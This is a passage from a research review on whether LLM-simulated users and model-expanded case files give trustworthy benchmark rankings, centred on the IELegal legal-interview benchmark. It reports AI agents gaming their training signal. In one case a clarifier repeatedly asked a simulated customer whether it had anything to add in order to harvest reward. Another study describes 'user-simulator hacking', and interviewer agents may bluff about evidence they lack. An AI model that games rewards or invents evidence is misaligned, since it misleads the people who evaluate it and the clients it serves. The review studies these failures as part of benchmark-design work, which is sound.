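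But those correlations cover 27 groups of conversations, each combining one agent with one difficulty level or type of document. A simulation can score well partly because it reproduces the lower ratings that hard problems receive. Dou and colleagues also report the correlation for the nine agents alone, which is closer to what a developer wants to know.

| Simulated user | Maths, 27 groups | Maths, nine agents | Documents, 27 groups | Documents, nine agents |
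|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Best profile for the task | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

In maths, even the wordy basic version ranked the agents almost perfectly, and the profile didn't help. Neither version ranked them well in document writing. The human ratings suggest this is because most of the agents were about equally good at that task. Seven of the nine averages lay between 8.45 and 8.82, whereas the maths averages ranged from 5.6 to 8.4. With about 50 conversations per agent, a second group of people might well have put those seven in a different order too.

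The profiles may also leak information about the ratings, because Dou and colleagues drew them from the same conversations whose ratings they wanted to predict. If a bad tutor frustrated a student, the profile may describe the student as easily frustrated, and the simulated student will then be frustrated with that tutor again. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately created this fault and found that it made the simulated ranking of agents less accurate. The leak matters less when a builder uses one fixed set of profiles for every agent, as Dou and colleagues did in their later comparison of 18 models.

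Other studies also find that simulated users agree with people on clear differences between systems but have trouble with close ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared 497 people's rankings of four systems with those of simulated counterparts. Simulated users that held their own conversations put the systems in the same overall order as people did. Those that only judged swapped the top two, which people had ranked close together. Both versions predicted an individual's preferences better than chance, but less well than the person's own repeated choices did.

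*AutoSim* (2026) ranked conversational search engines using simulated users and compared the result with a ranking by the US standards institute NIST. For 12 systems, the agreement was 0.66 on Kendall's tau, which means that the two rankings put about 83% of the pairs of systems in the same order. Among the six systems closest in quality, it was 0.33 on the 2023 data, which could be due to chance, and 0.87 on the 2024 data. The NIST ranking rests on judgements of which documents are relevant, so this result doesn't show that real searchers would rank the systems the same way.

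A ranking can also be good when the success rates behind it are far off. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, studied the decision to rely on an AI's answer after seeing only how it begins, and compared language models with published results for 15 combinations of subject and wording. One model, Qwen2.5-72B, ordered the combinations much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but its rates were wrong by 31 points on average. The ordering was easy to get right because people relied on confident wording more than 80% of the time and on hesitant wording less than 15% of the time. A rule that considered only the wording would have reached a correlation of 0.94. For the smaller differences between subjects, the model did worse than assuming there were none.

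A simulated user that ranks agents well may not be the one that behaves most like a person. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested six simulated users on 351 sessions in which real people had built websites, games and other products with an agent. The simulated user from SimulatorArena came closest to the human ranking of the agents, but one the team had built behaved most like people and kept best to each person's goals and requirements.

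### Why the studies differ on direction

Simulation overstated success in Zhou and colleagues' study and in the medical study, while Seshadri and colleagues found that it both overstated and understated success. One reason for the difference is the choice of tasks. Zhou and colleagues used every τ-bench task, and the agent handles most of them when the customer is clear and cooperative. Seshadri and colleagues deliberately included equal numbers of tasks that always failed and tasks that always succeeded in simulation, which gave people more chances to do better than the simulated customer.

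A lack of variety in simulated users could make scores too high on some tasks and too low on others. The same model given the same case tends to behave similarly each time, so the agent keeps succeeding if that approach suits it and keeps failing if the approach leads to a misunderstanding. People try different things, so their success rates are less extreme. Bean and colleagues' all-or-nothing results for the level of care fit this account, and so do the hardest tasks in the shopping study, once we allow for regression to the mean. On a benchmark with mostly manageable tasks, simulated users would overestimate the agent's success overall. None of the studies was designed to test this explanation.

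Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated customers, and the agent alone for 24% and 49%, respectively. People misunderstood the task or carried out only part of it, whereas simulated customers mostly followed their instructions, so more of their failures came from the agent. Zhou and colleagues' filter probably removed some of the human errors, and their newer agent may have made fewer errors. Both changes would raise the success rate with people, so the 63.6% in one study is hard to compare with the 45.2% in the other.

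### Participants who are playing a role too

Most of the people in these comparisons were not real customers or patients. In the τ-bench studies, they read a paragraph about someone else's order and pretended to be that person. They could look up the facts instead of remembering them, and they had nothing to lose if the agent made a mistake. Seshadri and colleagues also told participants not to invent anything beyond the instructions. Bean and colleagues used written medical cases to avoid putting anyone at risk, and acknowledge that this leaves out the urgency and stress of a real illness.

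It is hard to say which way this distorts the human results. Someone with a real problem may be more persistent and won't misread their own order. But they may also ramble, forget what they paid, or keep quiet about having dropped the item they want to return. A participant with a script has nothing to hide unless the script includes it. SimulatorArena is a partial exception, since its users chose their own problems and topics and rated the help they received, but they too were paid and had little to hide.

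In *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) paired 100,000 chatbot conversations, held by people who had come for their own reasons, with simulated versions. They found fairly low agreement in style and in how the conversation developed. The models were better at imitating people who wrote like a language model. This suggests that simulated users represent only a narrow part of the population, which would fit the larger calibration errors for some groups in the shopping study.

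Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, used real support chats from a telecommunications company. A classifier trained to tell real conversations from simulated ones caught every conversation that GPT-4o-mini generated. The team then trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on about 88,000 of the company's conversations. Sixteen volunteers who compared pairs of conversations found its output almost as realistic as the real ones, although the classifier still caught it 98% of the time. Training on real customers can therefore make a simulated one far more convincing. But the customers in the original chats were writing to human support staff, and they may write differently to a machine.

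Neither study compared an agent's success rate with real users to its success rate with their simulated counterparts. The τ-bench and medical studies did measure success, but their participants had no unfavourable facts of their own to protect. For legal interviews, none of these studies compares how the same agent performs with simulated clients and with real clients who have something to lose.

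## What goes wrong when a language model expands a thin case record?

The comparisons with people changed who played the user but not the case file, which can also distort results. Many source records are too short to support an interview, and how a test builder expands them can determine which agent scores best.

In IELegal's printed example, the defendant, Lu, punched Zhou in an argument over an unpaid referral fee. The record is three sentences long. A lawyer would want to know how large the fee was, whether anyone saw the punch, whether Zhou pushed Lu first and what Lu did afterwards. Wang and colleagues tell the agent to ask about evidence, motives and intentions, and one of their questioning strategies suggests asking about clothing, lighting and background noise. The record covers only the motive. Under IELegal's disclosure rule, the client answers "I don't know" to all the other questions,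 even one about the lighting at the gate where Lu stood arguing. An agent that asks ten careful questions may therefore learn less than one that asks only "What happened?"

Builders of simulated patients met this problem before they used large language models. *Towards Causality-Aware Inferring* (2020) describes simulators that look up each symptom in a stored record and answer "not sure" if it isn't there. Moist rales, a crackling sound in the lungs, are among the most useful symptoms to ask about because they help a doctor tell pneumonia from an infection of the upper airways. But a simulated patient with the upper-airway infection answered "not sure" about them 99.18% of the time, because hardly any record of that illness mentions them.

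A language model in the same position may make something up instead. *MoBayes* (2026), a study of diagnostic conversations, instructed simulated patients to express uncertainty about anything outside their profile, but they occasionally inferred a plausible answer from the rest of it. *MIND* (2026), a study of psychiatric consultations, forbade symptoms outside the profile, but an automatic audit still put the rate of unsupported symptoms at 3.1% for one of its simulated patients and 5.4% for the other. These improvised answers can differ between interviews, so two agents may end up with different cases. Case expansion avoids this by having a model invent the missing details once, before the interviews, so that every agent gets the same case. However, the invented details can then become part of the answer key.

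### How IELegal-augment fills the gaps

IELegal's second set of 1,000 cases, IELegal-augment, consists of expanded records. Wang and colleagues explain that many of the court descriptions contain little detail, and that adding plausible context makes the benchmark harder and better reflects how real cases vary in complexity. As in the basic set, 500 cases are for training and 500 for testing.

The prompt tells the model to act as an expert in reconstructing legal case narratives. The model receives the partial description, infers plausible missing details and writes a complete, logically consistent account in a formal, objective tone. The account must be one continuous paragraph, with no separate list of the additions. According to Wang and colleagues, the new material may include a longer timeline, hypothetical evidence, witness testimony, legal arguments, precedents, the defendant's background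 and the possible implications of the outcome.

The first step in building IELegal removes legal conclusions from the record, but the expansion can put legal argument back in. That is strange material for a client, since few defendants could cite a precedent. Wang and colleagues also state that the additions must remain consistent with the original charges and the verified facts, but the printed prompt requires only logical consistency and doesn't mention charges.

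They print Lu's original record but no expanded case, so this expansion is invented. In it, Lu has phoned Zhou three times that week about the money and drunk two beers at dinner before stopping Zhou's car. Zhou gets out and pushes Lu. A security guard sees the punch, and Lu later offers to pay the medical bills.

Lu can now answer most of the lawyer's questions, but the new answers are made up, and they appear in the same paragraph and the same official tone as the facts from the court. Someone who has only the expanded paragraph can't tell which details are real, and neither can a model that extracts the answer key from it. Wang and colleagues do not report how many facts the expansion adds to a case or whether a lawyer checked any of the results.

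### Invented facts in the answer key

The dismissed warehouse worker's file shows what this can do to a ranking. It has five source facts, among them her complaint about the blocked fire exit and the January warning for lateness. Suppose a model adds seven more:

- She made the complaint by e-mail.
- Her manager replied angrily.
- A colleague had also noticed the blocked exit.
- Her appraisals had been good.
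- The company held no meeting before dismissing her.
- It still owes her a month's pay.
- She has slept badly since.

Two agents interview her. Agent A recovers all five source facts but only one of the additions. Agent B asks the usual questions about witnesses, e-mails, unpaid wages and stress, and recovers six additions but misses her length of service and the warning. All these numbers are invented.

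| | Source facts | Added facts | Coverage of the expanded key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5 of 5 | 1 of 7 | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Agent B | 3 of 5 | 6 of 7 | 9 of 12 (75%) |

Agent B leads by 25 percentage points on the expanded key, although agent A leads by 100% to 60% on the facts that came from the record. In general, if a file has $s$ source facts and $e$ added ones, and an agent recovers the shares $c_s$ and $c_e$ of them, its coverage is

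$$\frac{s\,c_s + e\,c_e}{s+e}.$$

If every item counts equally, a record with five source facts and seven additions gets 7/12, or 58%, of its weight from the additions. Each addition reduces the weight of the source facts, so the distortion is largest in the cases that seemed to need the most expansion.

Agent B's questions were reasonable, since a lawyer should ask about witnesses and unpaid wages. A key limited to the source facts gives no credit for such questions when the record doesn't cover those subjects. Agent A may have been careless about them, and a five-fact key wouldn't show it. But the expanded key doesn't measure good questioning either. It gives credit for a question about a colleague who saw the exit and none for an equally sensible question about security cameras, because the model happened to write about the colleague.

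IELegal's own score works differently from coverage. A model extracts items $i_1, \dots, i_m$ from the client's replies, and a program finds the fact in the key $\mathcal{K}$ that is closest in meaning to each. The score is the average similarity:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_{k \in \mathcal{K}} \operatorname{sim}(i_j, k).$$

The formula divides by the number of items extracted, not the number of facts in the key, so facts that the agent never reached don't lower the score. A longer key also gives each item more chances of a close match. For the same replies, adding facts to the key can therefore raise the score but never lower it. The expanded cases may still be harder in practice, because the client's replies change along with the file.

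### Additions that an agent can guess

A language model asked for plausible details tends to supply typical ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that alcohol plays a part in 40 out of 100 real fights over money. A model that expands 100 such records separately, adding the details that seem most likely each time, might mention alcohol in 80 of them. An agent that always asks about drinking would then uncover a relevant event in 80 cases on the benchmark but only 40 with real clients, so the benchmark would double its apparent success rate. If the agent runs on a related model, it may also associate similar details with fights, and so ask about the ones the other model tends to invent.

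Nobody has measured this effect in IELegal, but studies of medical text give reasons to expect it. *Almost Clinical* (2026) examined mental-health records that two language models wrote for patient stories that were identical except for the ethnicity given in the prompt. The records from one model, Llama, differed by ethnicity in ways that clinical practice doesn't justify, which the paper attributes to social expectations in Llama's training texts. Both models had generated statements acknowledging the need to address racial stereotypes, but this apparently did not keep the stereotypes out of the records.

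*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) produced 3,128 automatic flags for stereotyped reasoning in the explanations that models gave in clinical evaluations. Among the named categories, 514 flags concerned links between a group and a disease, 253 concerned lifestyle, 193 mental health and 113 family history. A thin record often omits lifestyle and family history, so a model that expands it has to draw on such assumptions. This evidence is weak because no clinician confirmed the flags, most of them fell into a catch-all category, and the models were explaining their answers rather than writing case files.

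Generated cases can lack variety even when the model doesn't fall back on a stereotype. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), which tests medical values, used a model to write new cases based on published ones. It compared each draft with every case already accepted, using a numerical measure of similarity in meaning, and rejected the draft if its similarity to any of them reached 0.80. Such a filter removes near-copies, but it can still let through fifty street fights that differ in place and wording yet all involve alcohol and a helpful witness.

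### Additions that change the case

A seemingly harmless background detail can alter the legal position. In the invented expansion of Lu's case, Zhou pushes first, which may support a claim of self-defence or at least a lighter sentence. The three phone calls count against Lu, because they suggest that Lu had been pursuing Zhou and planned the confrontation. The real court convicted Lu of intentional injury and sentenced Lu to 12 months in prison on the facts before it, but it might have decided otherwise if Zhou had started the fight. A benchmark that uses the original judgment to grade advice on the expanded case would therefore be relying on a ruling about different facts.

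The same thing can happen in the dismissal case. The real question is whether the company dismissed the client for complaining about safety or for being late. If a model adds that the company held no meeting before dismissing her, an agent may be able to argue that the procedure was unlawful and barely address the warning.

In IELegal, additions also affect what the client hides, because a model labels the added events too. If it labels the two beers unfavourable, the client may conceal them, and an agent that asks about drinking gets credit for uncovering an invented fact. Additions can also reduce the share of events that are unfavourable. The punch and the injuries are the only unfavourable events among the five extracted from Lu's record. If an expansion brought the total to twelve without adding another unfavourable event, their share would fall from 40% to 17%, and an agent that never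 asked an awkward question would lose much less coverage.

An expanded case therefore differs from the original in more than difficulty. It is longer, it has more facts to find, and a model wrote part of it. The mix of favourable and unfavourable facts may also differ. The client needs more turns to tell the case, because the limit on each reply stays the same.

In IELegal, Wang and colleagues compared fixed questioning strategies with RPS, a trained program that picks a strategy before each question. On the expanded cases, RPS and the open-ended strategy, which invites the client to describe events freely, started behind the others but finished first and second. Wang and colleagues suggest that asking narrow questions too early limits how much an agent learns from a case rich in facts. That may be right, but open-ended questions could also do well because a smoothly written story is easy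 to retell in order, or because there are more facts for any reply to match. Comparing the two sets of cases can't separate these explanations because too many things changed at once, even if both sets contain the same 1,000 cases, which the paper implies but doesn't state.

### One model in several roles

When the same model writes a case, plays the client and grades the agent, each step can repeat the errors of the one before, and nothing in the process would contradict them. For example, a model that tends to portray dismissed workers as good at their jobs may add good appraisals to a worker's file, mention them readily when it plays her, and mark down the agent's memo for leaving them out.

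The legal benchmark in *Multi-Agent Simulator Drives Language Models for Legal Intensive Interaction* (Yue, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this arrangement. GPT-4o extracts the client's details from 693 real Chinese civil cases, plays the client, and judges most parts of the legal complaint that the agent drafts. It is also one of the agents under test. The two highest average scores went to a small model trained on conversations from the same kind of simulation (73.7) and to GPT-4o (71.4). No other agent reached 60. These two may well have been the best agents, and both the case facts and the reference complaints used in grading came from court documents. But we can't tell from this design how much of their lead came from familiarity with how GPT-4o plays a client and judges a complaint.

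In *Adaptive Question Selection from a Large Question Bank for Field Recovery*, Gui, Zandi and colleagues (2026) warn that their test of psychiatric interviews may have shared biases, because GPT-4o models played the patient, chose the questions for the best-performing agent and judged the transcripts. Their cases are less exposed to this problem than IELegal's because the researchers wrote the patients' stories themselves and fixed ten yes-or-no facts in advance as the answer key. If the simulated patient invents a holiday or a brother, the agent gets no points for discovering it. The researchers also read the transcripts to check for invented facts.

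Asking the model to check its own work offers limited protection. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), the same model wrote short patient stories and checked them against a psychological template. The Qwen model's stories passed on the first attempt with no violations. The paper treats this result as a warning about "fluent self-approval" rather than proof of quality. It adds that the dataset can't show whether the stories preserve the variety of real patients.

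### How many expanded cases fail a check?

The most detailed figures come from PsyCPG, Mohammadi and colleagues' system for turning psychiatric records into patient profiles. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote a profile for each of 320 cases. A separate call to the same model then checked each profile against its record for contradictions, unsupported additions and a poor fit with the diagnosis. Profiles with only minor warnings could be revised once. Of the 320 profiles, 212 passed, 16 of them after revision, while 35 still had warnings and 73 had errors.

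A third of the profiles failed, even though the writing instructions required the model to preserve the facts in the record and restricted what it could add. IELegal's printed prompt has no comparable restrictions. The failure rate doesn't measure how often the model invented facts, because a profile can also fail when the record itself fits its diagnosis badly. A profile that passes may still be inaccurate, since the checker can miss the same errors as the writer.

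The check also changed the mix of cases. Of the profiles for obsessive-compulsive and related disorders, 38 out of 40 passed, compared with 36 out of 76 for mood disorders. An agent that is good at recognising compulsions would score higher as a result, even if it is poor at recognising depression. A builder who discards faulty expansions should therefore compare the mix of disorders in the remaining cases with the original mix.

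But careful expansion didn't make the simulated patients less truthful in the interviews. The psychologists who questioned them flagged unsupported clinical facts in one of 30 interviews with the expanded profiles and in two of 30 with patients who had only the raw record. These numbers are too small to show that expansion reduces invention, but they suggest that leaving a record thin doesn't reliably prevent it, because the model may fill the gaps during the conversation.

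### The case for expansion

The best reason to expand a record is that real clients can answer questions about their own lives. An agent tested only on thin records may learn that follow-up questions are pointless, which is a bad lesson for legal or medical work. An expanded record contains answers to those questions, and every agent gets the same ones.

Model-written cases are also quick to produce and easy to adapt. *An Agentic AI Framework for Training General Practitioner Student Skills* (2025) reviews systems that generate medical cases for different settings and kinds of patient, and uses its own generator to set the difficulty and the patient's personality. Invented details such as the patient's brother matter little to a student practising an interview, but they matter more in a benchmark because it ranks agents by what they find out.

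Privacy is a weaker argument for expanding real records than for writing cases from scratch. Real medical conversations are hard to share. *TeleMedBench* (2026), by Zhu, Liu and colleagues, has 996 cases, and the 417 from real online consultations in China remain restricted, so outside researchers can't rerun the tests on them. A wholly invented patient avoids this problem, but an expanded record still contains the real person's story, mixed with things that person never did.

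Builders can control difficulty without changing the facts. Gui and colleagues kept each patient's story and the ten target facts fixed and varied only how open and how talkative the patient was. An agent that asked a fixed list of questions recovered about 92% of the facts from patients in their default manner but 59.5% from guarded patients who gave short answers. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) made simulated patients vaguer about where a symptom was, what it felt like, how long it had lasted, how it began and what made it better or worse. Clinicians found these patients more realistic than the earlier, more precise ones. In both cases the answer key stayed the same, so a longer list of facts can't explain a lower score.

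### Alternatives to unchecked expansion

The simplest alternative is to start from fuller records. For *CARE-Bench*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,500 published counselling cases and used GPT-4o to sort each into eight headings, such as family, life experiences and current concerns. They discarded profiles with missing information, and two psychologists corrected the rest against the original descriptions. The final benchmark has 500 clients, chosen for a balance of topics and personalities. The drawback is selection bias, since counsellors probably publish cases that are unusual or that went well, and the benchmark leaves out people about whom little is known.

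Experts can also build the key themselves. In a preliminary study for LexPilot, Zhang and colleagues chose 50 civil judgments that each turned on two disputed points. Two legal experts then picked the details in the court's findings that were needed to reach any conclusion on those points, and compared their selections. A key like this is short, but every item in it is real and matters to the outcome. DLawBench's annotators went further and wrote each fact twice, as the client believes it and as the court found it. This work takes far more skilled labour than writing a prompt, which is presumably why IELegal used a model.

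A cheaper compromise is to have models write drafts that experts review and correct. In the test of medical values, blinded experts reviewed every generated case before it was included. For TeleMedBench, models from three companies drafted the reference answers on diagnosis and treatment, and Zhu and colleagues had at least two physicians revise each case. Using several companies' models makes it less likely that one model's habits shape the whole answer key. Reviewers can reject additions that are implausible or legally misleading, but they can't confirm that a plausible addition happened.

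TeleMedBench mostly avoids inventing facts. It adds no medical history, symptoms or examination findings that the source doesn't support. Where a script needs an age or a family relationship that the source lacks, it assigns one and marks it as synthetic. During the conversation, the simulated patient normally treats missing information as unknown and must not turn it into a "no". But if it would be clearly implausible for a patient not to know something they could feel or see, the simulator may add a minimal detail that fits the case, though never a test result, an image finding or a treatment. Under that rule, Lu could say that the gate was lit but could not invent a security guard.

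To make these patients more lifelike, Zhu and colleagues borrow behaviour from real patients instead of facts. For each published case report, a model finds the real consultation with the most similar symptoms and adapts the way that patient asked questions and raised worries. The borrowed worries may not suit the new patient, but they don't add symptoms for the agent to discover. Unlike IELegal's "I don't know", the response to a requested self-examination or questionnaire also shows whether the evidence is missing or the patient doesn't know the answer, can't do what was asked or refuses.

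The remaining option is to expand the record and label the additions. In PsyCPG, every fact in a profile has a label for its origin: the source record, an elaboration based on the diagnosis, or character detail with no clinical role. One profile describes a 30-year-old woman who fears she has a serious disease, sometimes rabies. Her fear and her current avoidance of going out come from the record. The profile also says she used to be warm and sociable in small groups, which is character detail. The prompt for the model that plays her leaves out the labels, so she talks about facts of every origin in the same way, but a researcher can tell them apart afterwards. Mohammadi and colleagues use the same model to write the profile and label its facts, so some labels may be wrong.

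With such labels, the builder of the dismissal case could let the client mention her angry manager and her sleepless nights without counting them in the main score. Agent A would get 5 out of 5 and agent B 3 out of 5, and a separate figure could show that B asked about a wider range of topics. Separate scoring corrects the answer key, but invented details can still use up an agent's questions. If agent B spent four of its ten questions following up an e-mail that a model had invented, it had four fewer to ask about her disciplinary record.

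## Which agent behaviours can these benchmarks wrongly reward?

An agent that uses four questions on an invented e-mail loses marks through bad luck. A worse problem arises when a style of questioning gains marks only because of how the test was set up, since developers will then choose agents that use that style or train agents to use it. We can see how this can happen in IELegal, the benchmark based on Chinese criminal cases, because its builders published both the simulated client's rules and the lawyer's instructions.

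### A strategy that matches the client's rules

Wang and colleagues wrote four questioning strategies for the lawyer agent, drawing on Chinese books about legal consultation and negotiation.

| Strategy | What the agent does | Sample question, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Invites the client to tell the story freely | What happened that day? |
| Precise | Confirms single facts and asks for evidence | Was the contract signed on 10 May 2023? |
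| Corroborative | Checks the story from several angles | What was the lighting like? |
| Confrontational | Presses the client on facts that may be missing | Surveillance footage shows other people nearby. Why didn't you mention them? |

Under the confrontational strategy, the agent is first told that clients tend to answer truthfully when a lawyer asks directly and precisely about adverse information, but may otherwise conceal it or disclose only part of it. The simulated client is prompted to behave the same way, so the agent starts the interview with a description of the disclosure rule it is supposed to cope with.

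If the confrontational strategy had scored highest, the result would have shown only that the client model follows its instructions. The experiment can't test whether the rule describes real clients, because the simulated client follows it whether or not real clients do. Wang and colleagues could argue that the rule does describe real clients and so belongs in both prompts, and they may be right.

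Another problem is that the sample questions cite evidence the agent in IELegal doesn't have. One cites surveillance footage, and another cites meeting notes that mention "financial terms", but the agent knows only what the client has told it. Under the strategy, the agent is supposed to draw on existing evidence, but a model that imitates the examples has to make the evidence up.

IELegal's score doesn't directly penalise this bluff, because it depends only on how well the client's replies match the answer key, not on the agent's questions. If the bluff happens to target a hidden fact, the client has to admit it. If it concerns something outside the case file, the client answers "I don't know", and the agent has wasted one of its ten turns. The agent would lose marks only if the client went along with the false claim, because a made-up fact would match the answer key poorly. DLawBench's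 check for unsupported claims wouldn't catch the bluff either, since it covers the final memo and not the questions.

Wang and colleagues print no interview transcripts, so we can't tell how often their agents invented evidence. The tactic could easily backfire with a real client, who might ask to see the footage and would have good reason to distrust the lawyer after learning that there isn't any.

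### No innocent clients

IELegal's source cases also make suspicion look safer than it is. Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *CAIL2018*, started with 5.7 million published criminal documents and kept only judgments with a single defendant. They recorded the relevant law article, charge and prison term for each case, but never mention acquittals. An, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?*, state that the collection lacks innocent cases. They had two law students identify the people who were actually innocent among prosecutors' decisions not to bring charges, and added 462 such cases to their own version of the collection.

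IELegal uses the original collection, so an agent that assumes its client is guilty is never wrong about the verdict. It can still be wrong about details, but this carries little penalty. If the agent asks Lu, the defendant who punched Zhou over an unpaid fee, where he got the knife, the client's rules call for "I don't know" because no knife appears in the record. A real client would protest. IELegal also never tests how an agent handles an innocent client, who would have no unfavourable act to admit, however pointed the question.

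An and colleagues found a similar weakness in programs that predict the charge from a description of the facts. Under the dominant legal theory in China, a crime has four elements, one of which is the defendant's mental state. The team deleted every sentence about one element, which should have led the programs to predict innocence, but most did not. These programs don't interview anyone, but they too were trained almost entirely on convictions.

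The collection is also narrow, with ten of its 202 charges accounting for 79% of the cases. If IELegal's sample has a similar mix, an agent could do well by asking stock questions about a few common offences.

### What IELegal's score counts

Because IELegal's score is an average over the items extracted from the client's replies, each matched to the closest fact in the key, it doesn't show how much of the case the agent has uncovered. Suppose, with invented figures, that a case has four facts:

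- Agent A learns one of them, and the extracted item matches the key at 0.95. Its score is 0.95.
- Agent B learns all four, with matches of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.75. Its score is 0.85.

Agent A wins although it missed three quarters of the case. If agent B then gets the client to repeat the first fact in different words, and the new item also matches at 0.95, agent B's score rises to 0.87 even though it has learned nothing new.

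In this average, the time and place of the incident, which the client always gives when asked, count as much as unfavourable facts such as the punch. Wang and colleagues report no separate result for unfavourable facts, so a high score doesn't show that the agent got the client to reveal anything it was hiding.

The same measure also guides RPS (Reinforcement Prompt Selection), which picks a strategy before each question. Training used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher reward. The reward after round $t$ is

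$$r_t = \frac{d_{t-1} - d_t}{d_{t-1}},$$

where $d$ is meant to be the distance between what the agent knows and the full set of facts. An agent that halves the distance earns 0.5.

But the formula printed for $d$ in the legal experiment is the average similarity, which rises as the agent does better. Under this formula, a rise in similarity from 0.60 to 0.75 would give a reward of −0.25. The error is probably in the paper rather than the program, because RPS ended with higher similarity than the other methods. If the program used one minus the similarity, the same rise would give a reward of about 0.38.

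Even with that correction, the reward can discourage an agent from learning more. Suppose the agent has one item that matches at 0.95, so the distance is 0.05. If it then uncovers a second true fact that matches at 0.75, the average similarity falls to 0.85, the distance triples to 0.15, and the reward is −2. If it had instead asked about the first fact again and received an equally good match, the reward would have been zero. Cases this extreme may have been rare in RPS, but the reward is negative whenever a new true fact matches less well than the average so far.

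### Confrontation did not win

Wang and colleagues plot their results over the ten rounds of an interview. RPS finished highest on both the basic and the expanded cases. On the expanded cases, the exploratory strategy came second, ahead of the confrontational one. An agent with no strategy did worst among the fixed approaches. Strategies that a language model wrote anew before each question did worse than those based on legal practice.

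So the agent that had the client's rule in its prompt did not win, even against that client. The scoring may explain this, because an open question can bring out several neutral or favourable facts, and each counts as much as a fact the client was hiding. If a benchmark builder fixed this by scoring agents on the unfavourable facts they recover, the confrontational strategy would probably do better, and the overlap between the two prompts would then matter more.

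It is hard to tell what RPS learned. Wang and colleagues tested it on cases it hadn't seen in training, but the simulated client followed the same rules in training and testing. They also don't report how often RPS chose each strategy. It may have learned when to let a client talk and when to press for details, which would be useful with real clients too. It may also have learned when this simulated client gives answers that closely match the key.

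### A client who can leave

A simulated client that always answers direct questions can reward agents for skipping reassurance. In a hypothetical interview with four turns, a client is hiding four facts. Agent A asks four pointed questions. Agent B uses its first turn to explain that the conversation is confidential and that it needs to hear bad news as well as good, then asks three pointed questions. Under IELegal's rule, the client answers every question, so agent A learns four facts and agent B learns three.

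Now suppose that real clients answer each pointed question with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise end the interview. Agent A gets the second fact only if the client has answered both the first and the second question, and so on. Its expected yield is

$$0.7 + 0.7^2 + 0.7^3 + 0.7^4 \approx 1.77.$$

If reassurance raises the probability to 0.95, agent B can expect

$$0.95 + 0.95^2 + 0.95^3 \approx 2.71.$$

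The ranking reverses, and a developer who relied on the simulation would have chosen the worse agent.

The reversal depends on how likely clients are to answer and what they do when they don't want to. If they answered agent A's questions with a probability above about 0.85, agent A would still learn more facts on average than agent B. If they refuse a single question but stay for the next one, agent A can expect 2.8 facts and agent B 2.85, which is nearly a tie. Reassurance is therefore most valuable when one bad question can end the interview or make the client unwilling to say more.

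Simulated users seldom react that strongly. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) describes an experiment in which people shopped for clothes with an AI assistant. The researchers randomly assigned each shopping request to a helpful assistant or to one they had made confusing and bad at searching, without telling the shoppers. They then ran the same test with simulated shoppers. A model given only instructions on how to behave stayed unnaturally polite and patient with the bad assistant. Two simulators that drew on conversations between people and the helpful assistant, either as examples or as training data, showed more frustration and rejected more suggestions with the bad one.

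IELegal's simulated client has only instructions to follow, and none of them cover leaving or losing patience. An agent can accuse the client, repeat a question or claim to have footage without making it less likely to answer the next question.

### What agents learn from simulated users

The faults described so far can put the wrong agent at the top of a ranking. Training an agent with a simulated user can make the problem worse, because it changes the agent to suit whatever that user responds to. Zhou and colleagues found that most simulated customers make agents look more successful than human customers do, and an agent trained over thousands of conversations with such a customer has many chances to learn its habits.

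Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, saw this happen. They added a small model, the clarifier, to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. After the agent uses one of its software tools, the clarifier decides whether to ask the customer a question. Its reward is the amount by which the answer makes the customer's true goal more probable in the clarifier's own estimate:

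$$R = \log P(\text{goal} \mid \text{dialogue, question, answer}) - \log P(\text{goal} \mid \text{dialogue}),$$

averaged over the words and word fragments that make up the goal. In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of trainers. A question about payment brings out the number of her gift card and earns a reward of 0.65. Asking her to confirm a choice that she has already made earns −0.05.

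With this reward, the clarifier in early experiments with an ordinary, cooperative customer quickly settled on repeatedly asking whether the customer had anything to add. The simulated customer responded to each such question by revealing the next part of its instructions. Although the reward seems sensible because it favours useful questions over polite ones, the clarifier earned high rewards without learning to work out what was missing, and it did poorly in more complex situations.

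Deng and colleagues solved this by training the clarifier with a stricter customer, which answers vague questions with "No, that's all" or asks the clarifier to be more specific. They then tested it with the ordinary customer. Success over the retail and airline tasks averaged 17.8%, compared with 15.4% without a clarifier. The trained clarifier asked 1.3 questions per task, while the untrained one asked 4.2 and brought no improvement. The gain is small, and the success rates are low because the models are small. But the airline tasks were new to the clarifier, so it had learned more than the details of the retail tasks.

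However, training with the strict customer may also discourage useful open questions. The customer follows almost the same rule as IELegal's client, revealing information in response to specific questions but not open ones. An agent trained this way has no reason to ask a real client "Is there anything else I should know?", although that question could bring up something the agent would not have thought to ask about.

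Benchmarks may also reward agents for exploiting a simulated user's predictable replies. *LOGIGEN* (2026) compares training with two versions of one simulated user, one whose wording hardly varies between runs and one whose wording varies a good deal. The agent trained with the predictable version earned higher rewards, and earned them sooner. The paper interprets this as "user-simulator hacking", in which the agent learns phrasings that reliably get a favourable reply while its real competence declines, and recommends more varied simulated users. The reward curves alone don't establish hacking, because a predictable user may just be easier to serve.

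### Too many questions, or too few

An agent can learn to ask far more questions than a person would put up with, because simulated users don't get tired. *SpeakRL* (2025) trains agents to ask clarifying questions, but its reward doesn't penalise unnecessary ones. The paper acknowledges that this could encourage long or repetitive questioning.

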